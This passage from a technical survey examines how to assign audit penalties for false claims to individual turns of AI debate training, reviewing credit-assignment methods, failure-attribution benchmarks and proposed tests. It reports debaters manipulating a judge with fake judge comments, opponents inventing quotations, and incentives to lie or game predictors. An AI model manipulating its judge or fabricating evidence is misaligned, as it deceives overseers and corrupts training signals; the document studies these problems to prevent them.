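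### Search agents with a known answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a similar measurement for agents that answer questions by searching through documents. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the record after each search or page view and computes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer. The gap d is the negative of this number plus a small constant, so it shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The credit for a turn is

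log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

Halving the gap earns the same credit however large the gap is. If we ignore the small constant, shrinking the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while shrinking it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits add up to the logarithm of the first gap divided by the last, so an agent cannot collect more by adding useless searches.

A search often returns only links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore average each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, giving later turns less weight. They add a fifth of the result to the usual GRPO advantage, along with a term that ties the last few turns to the final outcome.

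On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, a four-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE. The corresponding scores for a 30-billion-parameter model were 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. Averaged over four benchmarks, the smaller model scored 29.5 with GRPO and 34.0 with TRACE, and the larger one scored 32.5 and 38.1. When TRACE used plain changes in log-probability instead of the ratio, it scored 32.4 on BrowseComp-Plus, so more than half of its gain over GRPO depended on the ratio.

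The length of the look-ahead also mattered. The longest look-ahead scored 28.9, below the 30.0 scored without any turn-level credit. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the drop is consistent with the concern about passing a rebuttal's penalty back too far.

Unlike RUDDER, TRACE adds credit to the original reward without a correction term to offset it. An agent can therefore gain reward by making the correct answer predictable, even if it then answers wrongly. Tao and colleagues keep the turn-level weight low for a related reason. Larger weights let the frozen model's predictions outweigh the final outcome and reduced the score to 31.1.

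### What an audit report could supply

RREDCoT and TRACE both need a reference text. An audit could supply either the correct answer to the debate's question or a written finding about what was false.

Suppose a load test shows that the bridge is unsafe, so the correct answer is "no". A trainer could measure how each turn changes the probability of "no", but this would measure how persuasive the turn is, regardless of whether it is honest. The false claim about the inspection and the true design load in turn 1 both make "no" less likely, so the debater would lose reward for both. If the bridge were safe, the false claim would earn a reward because it makes the correct answer more likely.

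A finding is a better target. Suppose the auditor writes, "The debater denied that the last inspection found corrosion, but the inspectors recorded it." A model given only turns 1 and 2 should assign this sentence a low probability. The probability should be much higher after turn 3 because the transcript then contains the denial, even if the model can't detect that the denial is false.

The table shows a penalty of 100 split among the debater's turns in proportion to invented changes in the two probabilities. It leaves out the changes during the opponent's turns.

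| Debater's turn | Change in the probability of "no" | Penalty | Change in the finding's log-probability per token | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: true design load | −15 points | −30 | +0.1 | −8 |
| 3: false claim | −25 points | −50 | +1.0 | −83 |
| 5: repetition and a true remark | −10 points | −20 | +0.1 | −8 |

An auditor who writes such a precise finding has nearly identified the false claim, so a trainer could ask a language model to match it to a turn. Scoring is more useful when the finding is vague. A finding such as "The debater misrepresented the condition of the bridge" could still point to turn 3, although more of the penalty would go to other turns.

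Either way, this covers only debates that failed an audit. The trainer would still need a classifier to find similar claims in the others.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) assigns turn-level credit to agents without a verifier. It rewards turns for changing the support for an answer and adds a separate outcome reward at the final turn. This may help when nobody knows the answer, but a method with no outside check cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one that sounds the same.

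### One score for a whole conversation

Conversation is closer to debate than solitary reasoning is. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used a dataset of 1,656 recorded video calls that lasted 31 minutes on average. After each call, the participants rated how positive they had felt. Lee and colleagues wanted to convert that single score into a reward for each turn, and use those rewards to train Llama 2, a language model, to be a better conversational partner.

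They first tried three existing methods, adding a small reward model to a language model already trained to summarize conversations. They measured error as the squared difference between the actual score and the sum of the predicted turn rewards. RUDDER's error was 286 and IRCR's was 394, both worse than the 245 from predicting the average score every time. RRD, which fits the total from random subsets of turns, had the lowest error at 172, which still leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained.

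RRD's turn rewards were also nearly flat, as expected from a method that penalizes uneven rewards. They differed little between turns that made the listener look pleased and turns that didn't. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second training target, which is 1 if a classifier detects a positive expression on the listener's face after the turn and 0 otherwise. They call the combination GELI.

A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), uses a language model to divide a conversation's final score among the speaker's remarks. The researchers gave o3-mini the transcript and the score and asked it to assign each remark a positive, negative or zero share, with the shares adding up to the score. They then trained a small reward model to predict these shares from the text alone. In a second version, the prompt also described the listener's pitch, gaze and facial expressions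 in words.

Crowd workers in both studies compared replies from the trained models. The table gives the error in the predicted session score and the percentage of cases in which raters said they would use the model again. The sets of models differed between the two years, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Source of the turn rewards | Error | Use again, 2024 | Use again, 2025 |
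|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | – | 28.0% | 16.3% |
| RRD alone | 172 | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| Facial expression alone | 1,546 | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| RRD and facial expression (GELI) | 177 | 41.7% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini, text only | 25 | – | 20.0% |
| o3-mini with the listener's behaviour | 24 | – | 21.3% |

RRD alone made the model much worse than no training, although it had the lowest error of the three older methods. For a debate trainer this is the most worrying result in the two studies, because it shows that a decomposition can predict totals better than other methods and still produce turn rewards that damage the policy. The task should be easier for the debates here, which have six turns, than for the calls, which averaged 159. But every call came with an informative score, and only 50 of the 1,000 audited debates fail.

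The language model's low error is weaker evidence about blame than it seems, because o3-mini knew the score it had to split and its shares could add up correctly however badly it placed them. The human ratings are better evidence, and in them GELI did slightly better than either version of the newer method on this question. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* reports that one of its versions did best on six of nine questions, including how interesting and specific the replies were. The newer method's advantage is that nobody had to design a reward for facial expressions by hand.

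The text-only version also had trouble when the text lacked the decisive information. In one call, a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college. From the words alone, o3-mini gave the question a neutral or slightly positive share, but it gave a clearly negative share when the prompt included the listener's reaction. On a second dataset, of artificial conversations, the text-only version did no better than the original model. On a third dataset, of emotional support conversations, the text-only version raised the percentage of raters who would use the model again from 17% to 31%.

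In the bridge debate, the inspection report serves the same purpose as the listener's face. A trainer could ask a language model to split −100 among the debater's turns without any failed audits to learn from, but without the report the model might penalize the boldest claim instead of the false one. The researchers also warn that small changes in the prompt can change the shares considerably. And if the prompt requires the shares to add up to −100, the model must assign the whole penalty even when it can't tell what went wrong. Letting the model leave part of the penalty unassigned, and applying that part at the end as a correction term, would be safer.

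### Learning to check steps from verdicts

A trainer can also teach a model to find the faulty step itself. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes TIPS, which trains a language model to check solutions using only labels for whether each final answer was right. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the answer is correct. Its reward depends only on that prediction. Checking the steps carefully helps it predict correctly, so training improves the checking too.

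ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, or recognise that there is none. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a four-billion-parameter model's F1 score on the benchmark from 60.3 to 85.2. TIPS reached 77.7 with another version of the same model. Using that version and 197,000 labelled solutions, two earlier methods that also learn step scores from outcomes reached only 45.3 and 41.5.

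The written reasoning appears to be essential. Training improved the step score by 13.9 points with reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when the model output its labels directly.

Audit verdicts are the kind of label TIPS needs. A checker trained on them reads the finished transcript, so it can use the opponent's rebuttal in turn 4 to mark the claim in turn 3 as false. The trainer could then place the audit penalty on that claim, whereas prediction differences would leave most of the penalty on turn 4.

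However, a model can check a step in algebra by reasoning alone, while it needs the report to check a claim about an inspection. The gains were smaller outside maths. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to failures caused by something the agent didn't do, which leave no faulty step to mark. Omissions would cause the same difficulty in debates if auditors penalized them.

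A model can also learn to predict the outcome without learning to judge the steps. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept getting better at predicting whether the answer was right, while its step score peaked early and then fell. The researchers suspect it had found a shortcut, and suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the model's reasoning starts to get shorter.

The audited transcripts would also need some balancing, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all predict a pass. Collecting 3,200 verdicts at an audit rate of 1% would take 320,000 debates, and only about 160 of the verdicts would be failures.

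### Debate training and the judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model through debate on maths problems, without redistributing the reward. The model played both sides. The debater wrote a solution, the opponent criticised it, and in some runs the debater then wrote a rebuttal. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times. The debater's reward was the share of votes it won, and the opponent got the rest. The solution and the rebuttal received the same reward.

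For comparison, they trained the model against the same judge without an opponent. It soon learned to manipulate the judge, for example by inserting fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained some form of manipulation. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

With an opponent, the judge's decisions and the solutions both stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, since a trainer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

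Even with debate, the players sometimes exploited the judge. In early experiments, the opponent wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the opponent routinely invented quotations and falsely accused the debater of misreading the problem. Telling the opponent to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. A rebuttal helped the weaker judge, though the debater filled it with capital letters and accusations. It did not help the stronger judge.

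An opponent that invents quotations could also mislead a return predictor that relies on rebuttals. Keeping the predicted penalty out of the opponent's reward does not prevent this, because the opponent still has an incentive to fool the judge. Auditors should therefore check both sides and penalize falsehoods by either, especially when one model plays both roles, since a habit of inventing quotations in one may carry over to the other.

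### Several versions of the same turn

Kenton and colleagues' sampling method isolates the effect of a turn without decomposing the return. They call it prefix-then-diverge, and it works as follows:

1. Choose one turn at random.
2. Generate the debate once up to that point.
3. Sample several versions of the chosen turn and complete the debate once from each.
4. Update the model only on the chosen turn, using the reward of each completed debate.

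Suppose the trainer chooses turn 3 of the bridge debate and samples 16 versions. All 16 debates share the same opening and first reply. Eight versions make the false claim and eight admit the corrosion. Any difference in average return between the two groups, beyond chance, must come from turn 3 and its consequences. The true design load in turn 1 is the same in all 16 debates, so it receives no penalty. Turn 5 differs between the debates, but the model isn't updated on it this time.

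Zhang proves that such a comparison identifies the causal effect of a turn if every branch starts from the same state and continues under the same rules. The state must include everything that influences the rest of the debate. For example, if the debater can read its own earlier private reasoning, the trainer must restore that reasoning along with the visible transcript. Scores from judges and learned predictors are only stand-ins for the causal effect until someone checks them against real continuations.

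Even when every debate gets an informative reward, the method trains only one turn per group of debates, so a debater with three turns needs about three times as many groups to train them all equally.

Rare audits add a much larger problem because they make the measured difference noisy. With eight debates of each kind, its standard error is about 3.5, five times the true difference of 0.7. The trainer would still need about 800 debates with the false claim, as with ordinary Monte Carlo estimation. Sharing a beginning prevents the penalty from being assigned to turn 1, but it doesn't reduce the variance from random audits.

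A return predictor can remove that luck, and its task here is simpler than in RUDDER. It only has to score the finished transcript, because the shared beginning already shows which turn made the difference. In the debate where the predictor doesn't recognise the false claim until the opponent quotes the report, its final prediction is a 90% chance of a failed audit, or an expected penalty of 0.90. If it predicts 3% for the honest versions, the false claim is worth 0.8 − 0.90 = −0.10 and the admission is worth 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47. The remaining noise comes mainly from winning and losing, so the difference would be about two and a half standard errors with a single group of 16. The penalty reaches turn 3 although the evidence appeared in turn 4, and it would still reach turn 3 if the rebuttal came in turn 6.

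The debater could still exploit the predictor's errors unless the trainer added the correction in audited debates, which would bring back some of the noise. The extra debates also require computation, but none of the auditor's time, which is scarcer.

Auditors can improve the predictor by checking several versions from the same group. Two debates that are identical up to turn 3, only one of which fails its audit, are much more informative than two failures on different subjects, because neither the topic nor the opening can account for the different results.

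## Testing whether the penalty reaches the false claim

Before training a debater, a trainer can check where the return predictor would put the penalty. This check requires debates with a false claim at a known turn. The trainer can make them by planting false claims in debates that passed an audit.

### Planting false claims

Researchers have built large test sets for AI agents in the same way. One of them, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. For debates, the procedure could be:

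1. Set aside 100 debates that passed an audit, and keep them out of the predictor's training data.
2. Make three copies of each debate. In each copy, have the debater rewrite a different one of its three turns to include a claim that the source documents contradict.
3. Let both sides write the rest of the debate again, and have an auditor check the new turns. Redo any copy that contains a second falsehood.
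4. Give the predictor each transcript without any sign of where the planted claim is, and record the redistributed reward for every turn.

The trainer should plant claims equally often in each turn, because a predictor can look accurate by favouring one position. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested methods for finding the step where customer-service agents went wrong. In three of their five sets of runs, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up early, and the labelling convention treated the step where they gave up as the error. With three copies of each debate, always choosing the same debater turn is right exactly a third of the time, so the predictor has to beat that.

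The trainer also has to remove accidental clues to the planted claim. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) examined 811 runs from Who&When Pro that included a separate record of the instructions given to each agent. In 636 of them, only the step with the inserted error didn't match this record, so a program could find the error without understanding the run. They deleted the record before testing. In a debate, a planted claim might stand out because a different model wrote it or its turn is unusually long, so the debater whose turn it is should write the claim, at the usual length.

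### What to measure

The main measure is the share of the penalty that goes to the turn with the false claim. This is stricter than Patil and colleagues' detection rate, which counts any above-average reward as a success. A second measure is how often that turn gets the largest penalty among the debater's three turns.

The trainer should also total the amounts on the debater's true turns, on the opponent's turns and in the correction term separately, because they have different causes. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent logs, similarly separates the origin of an inserted error from its first visible sign and later symptoms. As in the two unfavourable bridge debates, a large amount on the opponent's turns suggests reliance on the rebuttal, and a large correction suggests missing information. Penalties on true turns are the most harmful because they teach the debater to avoid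 honest statements.

### The swap test

In the swap test, the trainer replaces the false claim with a true one and keeps the rest of the debate the same. In the bridge debate, the trainer might change turn 3 to state that the last inspection found minor corrosion. Turn 5 repeats the false claim, so the trainer has to change it too, or the debate would still fail its audit. The predicted penalty should then fall.

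Comparing the predictions immediately after the changed turn tests the response to the claim itself. It also helps to compare them at the end of the debate, when the transcript still contains the opponent's attack on what is now a true statement. A predictor that relies on rebuttals will still predict a failure there.

Rewriting a sentence can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to whether the sentence is true. As a control, the trainer can reword the false claim without making it true, which should leave the prediction about the same. If the predictor reads the source documents, the trainer can run a stricter test by leaving the debate unchanged and editing the inspection report so that it records no corrosion. This makes the sentence in turn 3 true without changing its wording, so the wording cannot explain a lower prediction.

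Keeping the other turns unchanged isolates the predictor, but in training the opponent would respond differently to a true claim. To include this effect, the trainer can let the debate continue several times from each version. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a similar control for agents that use software tools. The researchers restart a run with a different action at the suspected step and let the agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of five continuations with the original action, so that a lucky second attempt doesn't count as a repair.

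### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They compare a predictor that has access to the source documents with one that doesn't, on the 300 planted debates. The rewards are averages and add up to −100.

| Invented result | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the question alone | −5 | −5 |
| Turn with the false claim | −58 | −9 |
| Debater's other turns | −7 | −11 |
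| Opponent's turns | −18 | −45 |
| Correction term | −12 | −30 |
| False claim gets the largest penalty of the debater's turns | 84% | 41% |
| Swap test: fall in predicted chance of failure just after the turn | 55 points | 2 points |
| Swap test: fall at the end of the debate | 64 points | 7 points |

Without documents, the predictor picks the right turn slightly more often than the 33% expected from always picking the same position. But in the swap test, it barely distinguishes a false claim from a true one, and most of its penalty follows the opponent's attack.

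The required difference depends on how much the debater gains by lying. In the bridge debate, the false claim raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, a gain of 0.3. If each turn gets only its own reward and the trainer multiplies the predictions by the 1% audit rate, the difference must exceed 30 points to outweigh that gain. A difference of 55 points lowers the reward for the false claim by 0.55, which is enough. A difference of 2 points lowers it by only 0.02, so training would favour the lie.

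The trainer should also run the predictor on the 100 original debates, since falsehoods are much rarer in practice than in the test. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that if their detector wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct when 5% of runs failed, and only 6% when 1% failed. Likewise, even if the predictor does well on planted claims, most of the debaters it penalizes in practice could be honest.

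Reading some transcripts alongside their rewards also helps, because averages can hide odd behaviour. Tao and colleagues did this for failed searches. In one, the agent had found the right answer but then mistook an echo of its own query for evidence of another answer. The turn where it made this mistake received a credit of −4.83, and a reader would blame the same turn.

### How well language models find the faulty step

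A trainer could skip the return predictor and ask a language model which turn contains the falsehood. The best evidence on whether this works comes from the logs of failed AI agents.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent at fault and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. GPT-4o's best accuracies were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step, each averaged over several settings. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps.

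*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved the prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. The short logs in the table average 9 steps and the long ones average 29.

| Model | Tested by | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
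| Random choice | Zhang and colleagues | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, original prompt | Zhang and colleagues | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | Ma and colleagues | 57.4% | 59.2% | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5, improved prompt | Ma and colleagues | 62.4% | 59.2% | 45.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 65.1% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 61.9% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 39.3% |
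| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 66.7% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The GPT-4o and GPT-5 results come from tests in which the model was also given the correct answer to the task. Zheng and colleagues used only part of the benchmark, apparently 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 led on the long ones by a single log. Even so, these 2026 models clearly did better than GPT-4o did with the original prompt, although they still missed the step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

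Much of the early difficulty came from the prompt. GPT-4o sometimes named a step beyond the end of the log, so Ma and colleagues numbered the steps. In their tests, numbering them raised its step accuracy on long logs from 6% to 21%, and adding the experts' labelling guidelines raised it to 24%. A trainer who asks a model to find a false claim should likewise number the turns and include the auditors' criteria.

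Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. Some logs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In others, two agents shared the blame or the labelled step had no clear error. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the logs when the label was certain and 7% when it was uncertain. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a 289-case benchmark that allows several valid answers. A debate with one planted falsehood avoids most of this ambiguity. But in a real failed debate, auditors may disagree about whether the false claim is a misquotation or the conclusion the debater drew from it. In that case, the test should accept either.

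Missing information also lowers accuracy. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures from three systems and recorded what each agent had read as well as what it wrote. A language-model agent that could search these records named the right step in 30.3% of cases and the right agent in 65.9%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures were about 17% and 54%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33.3%. The benefit of fuller records is another reason to supply the source documents for debates.

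In one of the three systems, the method found 52% of errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. If debates are similar, false claims in the opening will be the hardest to find, so the planted-claim test should report results for each position separately.

The labelling rule in this benchmark would not suit an audit penalty. If a fact-checking agent misses an error, Chen and colleagues blame that agent, because the run could still have succeeded until then. In a debate, that would mean blaming the opponent for not refuting the false claim.

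Zheng and colleagues found that models can contain more information about the faulty step than they give in their answers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers of a model's internal activations, to score every step. With open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probes found the faulty step in 37% to 48% of short logs, while prompting the same models found it in at most 24%. Training the probes requires logs with labelled steps, so a debate trainer could try this if auditors had named the false claim in enough transcripts.

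### From agent logs to debates

In agent logs, as in debates, an early mistake may only become visible several turns later, in something another participant writes. Finding the turn should be easier in a debate, because there are only three candidate turns here and the opponent has a reason to point out errors. Agent-level accuracy has no equivalent in debate when the audit already identifies the side that made the false claim. But training may teach a debater to make falsehoods hard to notice, while the agents in these logs made ordinary mistakes.

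The closest match is a set of runs from DyLAN, a debate-based system, with inserted errors. Guo and colleagues compared eight methods on these runs and counted an answer as correct if it named any turn by the right agent in the right round. By that measure, the methods found the faulty step in 34% to 57% of the runs.

Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Guo and colleagues' method located 80.9% of the errors inserted into runs of the agent system Magentic-One, but only 31.0% of the natural errors in Who&When's long logs, which come from the same system. The two sets differ in other ways, so insertion may not explain the whole gap. But *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) also leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because models already do nearly as well as possible on them. A trainer should therefore repeat the measurements on real failures. For example, auditors could name the false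 claim in 10 of the 50 failed debates, and the trainer could keep those 10 out of the predictor's training data.

### Comparing methods in training

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to redistribute audit penalties in debate. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues comes closest, but it used neither audits nor redistribution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use round-by-round rewards, but these come from the rules of their debate, not from redistributing a penalty.

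A trainer would therefore have to test redistribution against simpler methods. Each run should start from the same model and use the same questions, audit rate and penalty. Four baselines seem most useful:

| Baseline | Where the penalty goes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | All the debater's turns | Whether redistribution helps at all |
| Auditor names the claim | The false claim | How much accurate placement could help |
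| Language model locates the claim | The turn it names | Whether a return predictor is necessary |
| Prefix resampling | The turn that varies between debates with the same beginning | Whether generating more debates works as well |

The third baseline is practical at scale. The training described in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) used a language-model judge to assign credit to individual turns. An analysis of 577,585 turns found that the judge concentrated credit in the early and middle parts of each run. This is plausible, since agents often make important decisions there, but it doesn't show that the judge credited the right turns.

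Training one debater with the redistributed penalties shuffled among its turns would also be a useful control. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) shows how scores can look much more useful without this kind of comparison. In 30 failed runs of a text-based household game, some methods scored the steps to decide where to try a different action. With two of these methods, the new action raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original one. But the chosen steps beat randomly selected steps by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

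The main outcome is the number of falsehoods per debate, measured by auditing every debate in a fresh sample. To reliably detect a drop from 5% to 2.5% in the share of debates with a falsehood, the trainer needs about 900 audited debates per method, or 4,500 in total for redistribution and the four baselines. That is more than four times the 1,000 audits available for training.

A cheaper first experiment could use questions about a database, so that a program can check every claim. The experimenters would give the training algorithm the program's verdicts on 1% of debates and use the other verdicts only for measurement. Kenton and colleagues likewise used the correct answers only for measurement in their debate training.

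The trainer should compare the methods throughout training, at equal numbers of audits. If redistribution preserves the total reward, its advantage should be faster learning, which a comparison at the end could miss. The comparison should also include the time auditors spend naming claims. The three experts who labelled the logs in Who&When needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log.

Win rate shows whether honesty has made the debater less competitive. It should be measured against a fixed opponent, because if the opponent trains alongside the debater, the win rate can stay steady while both improve. A higher win rate can also mean the debater has learned to fool the judge, so Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's decisions matched the correct answers, using a correlation that is less sensitive than accuracy to an imbalance between right and wrong answers.

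### Fewer falsehoods or fewer claims?

A debater can also make fewer false claims by becoming vague. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) reports a related effect in a group of small language models trained to find contradictions in a collection of texts. When the penalty for wrong claims was small, the models made more claims and a smaller share of them were correct. A large penalty reversed this but also suppressed correct findings.

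Some caution is the right response to an audit penalty. Suppose a claim raises the chance of winning by w, and the debater is right about such claims with probability q. With an expected penalty of 1 for a falsehood, the claim is worth making only if

w > 1 − q

If w is 0.1, the debater should make the claim only when it is more than 90% likely to be true. Penalties assigned to true claims raise this threshold and can stop the debater from making a claim that is almost certainly true.

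The trainer should count checkable claims as well as false ones, because a debater can reduce its falsehoods simply by claiming less. Suppose a debater makes an average of ten checkable claims per debate before training, of which 0.5 are false, and four afterwards, of which 0.2 are false. Falsehoods per debate have fallen by 60%, but the share of claims that are false is still 5%.

Even the share of true claims can rise if the debater switches to trivial facts. A better check is to ask questions for which the documents contain a decisive fact and measure how often the debater states it. In the bridge debate, the decisive fact would be the corrosion recorded at the last inspection.
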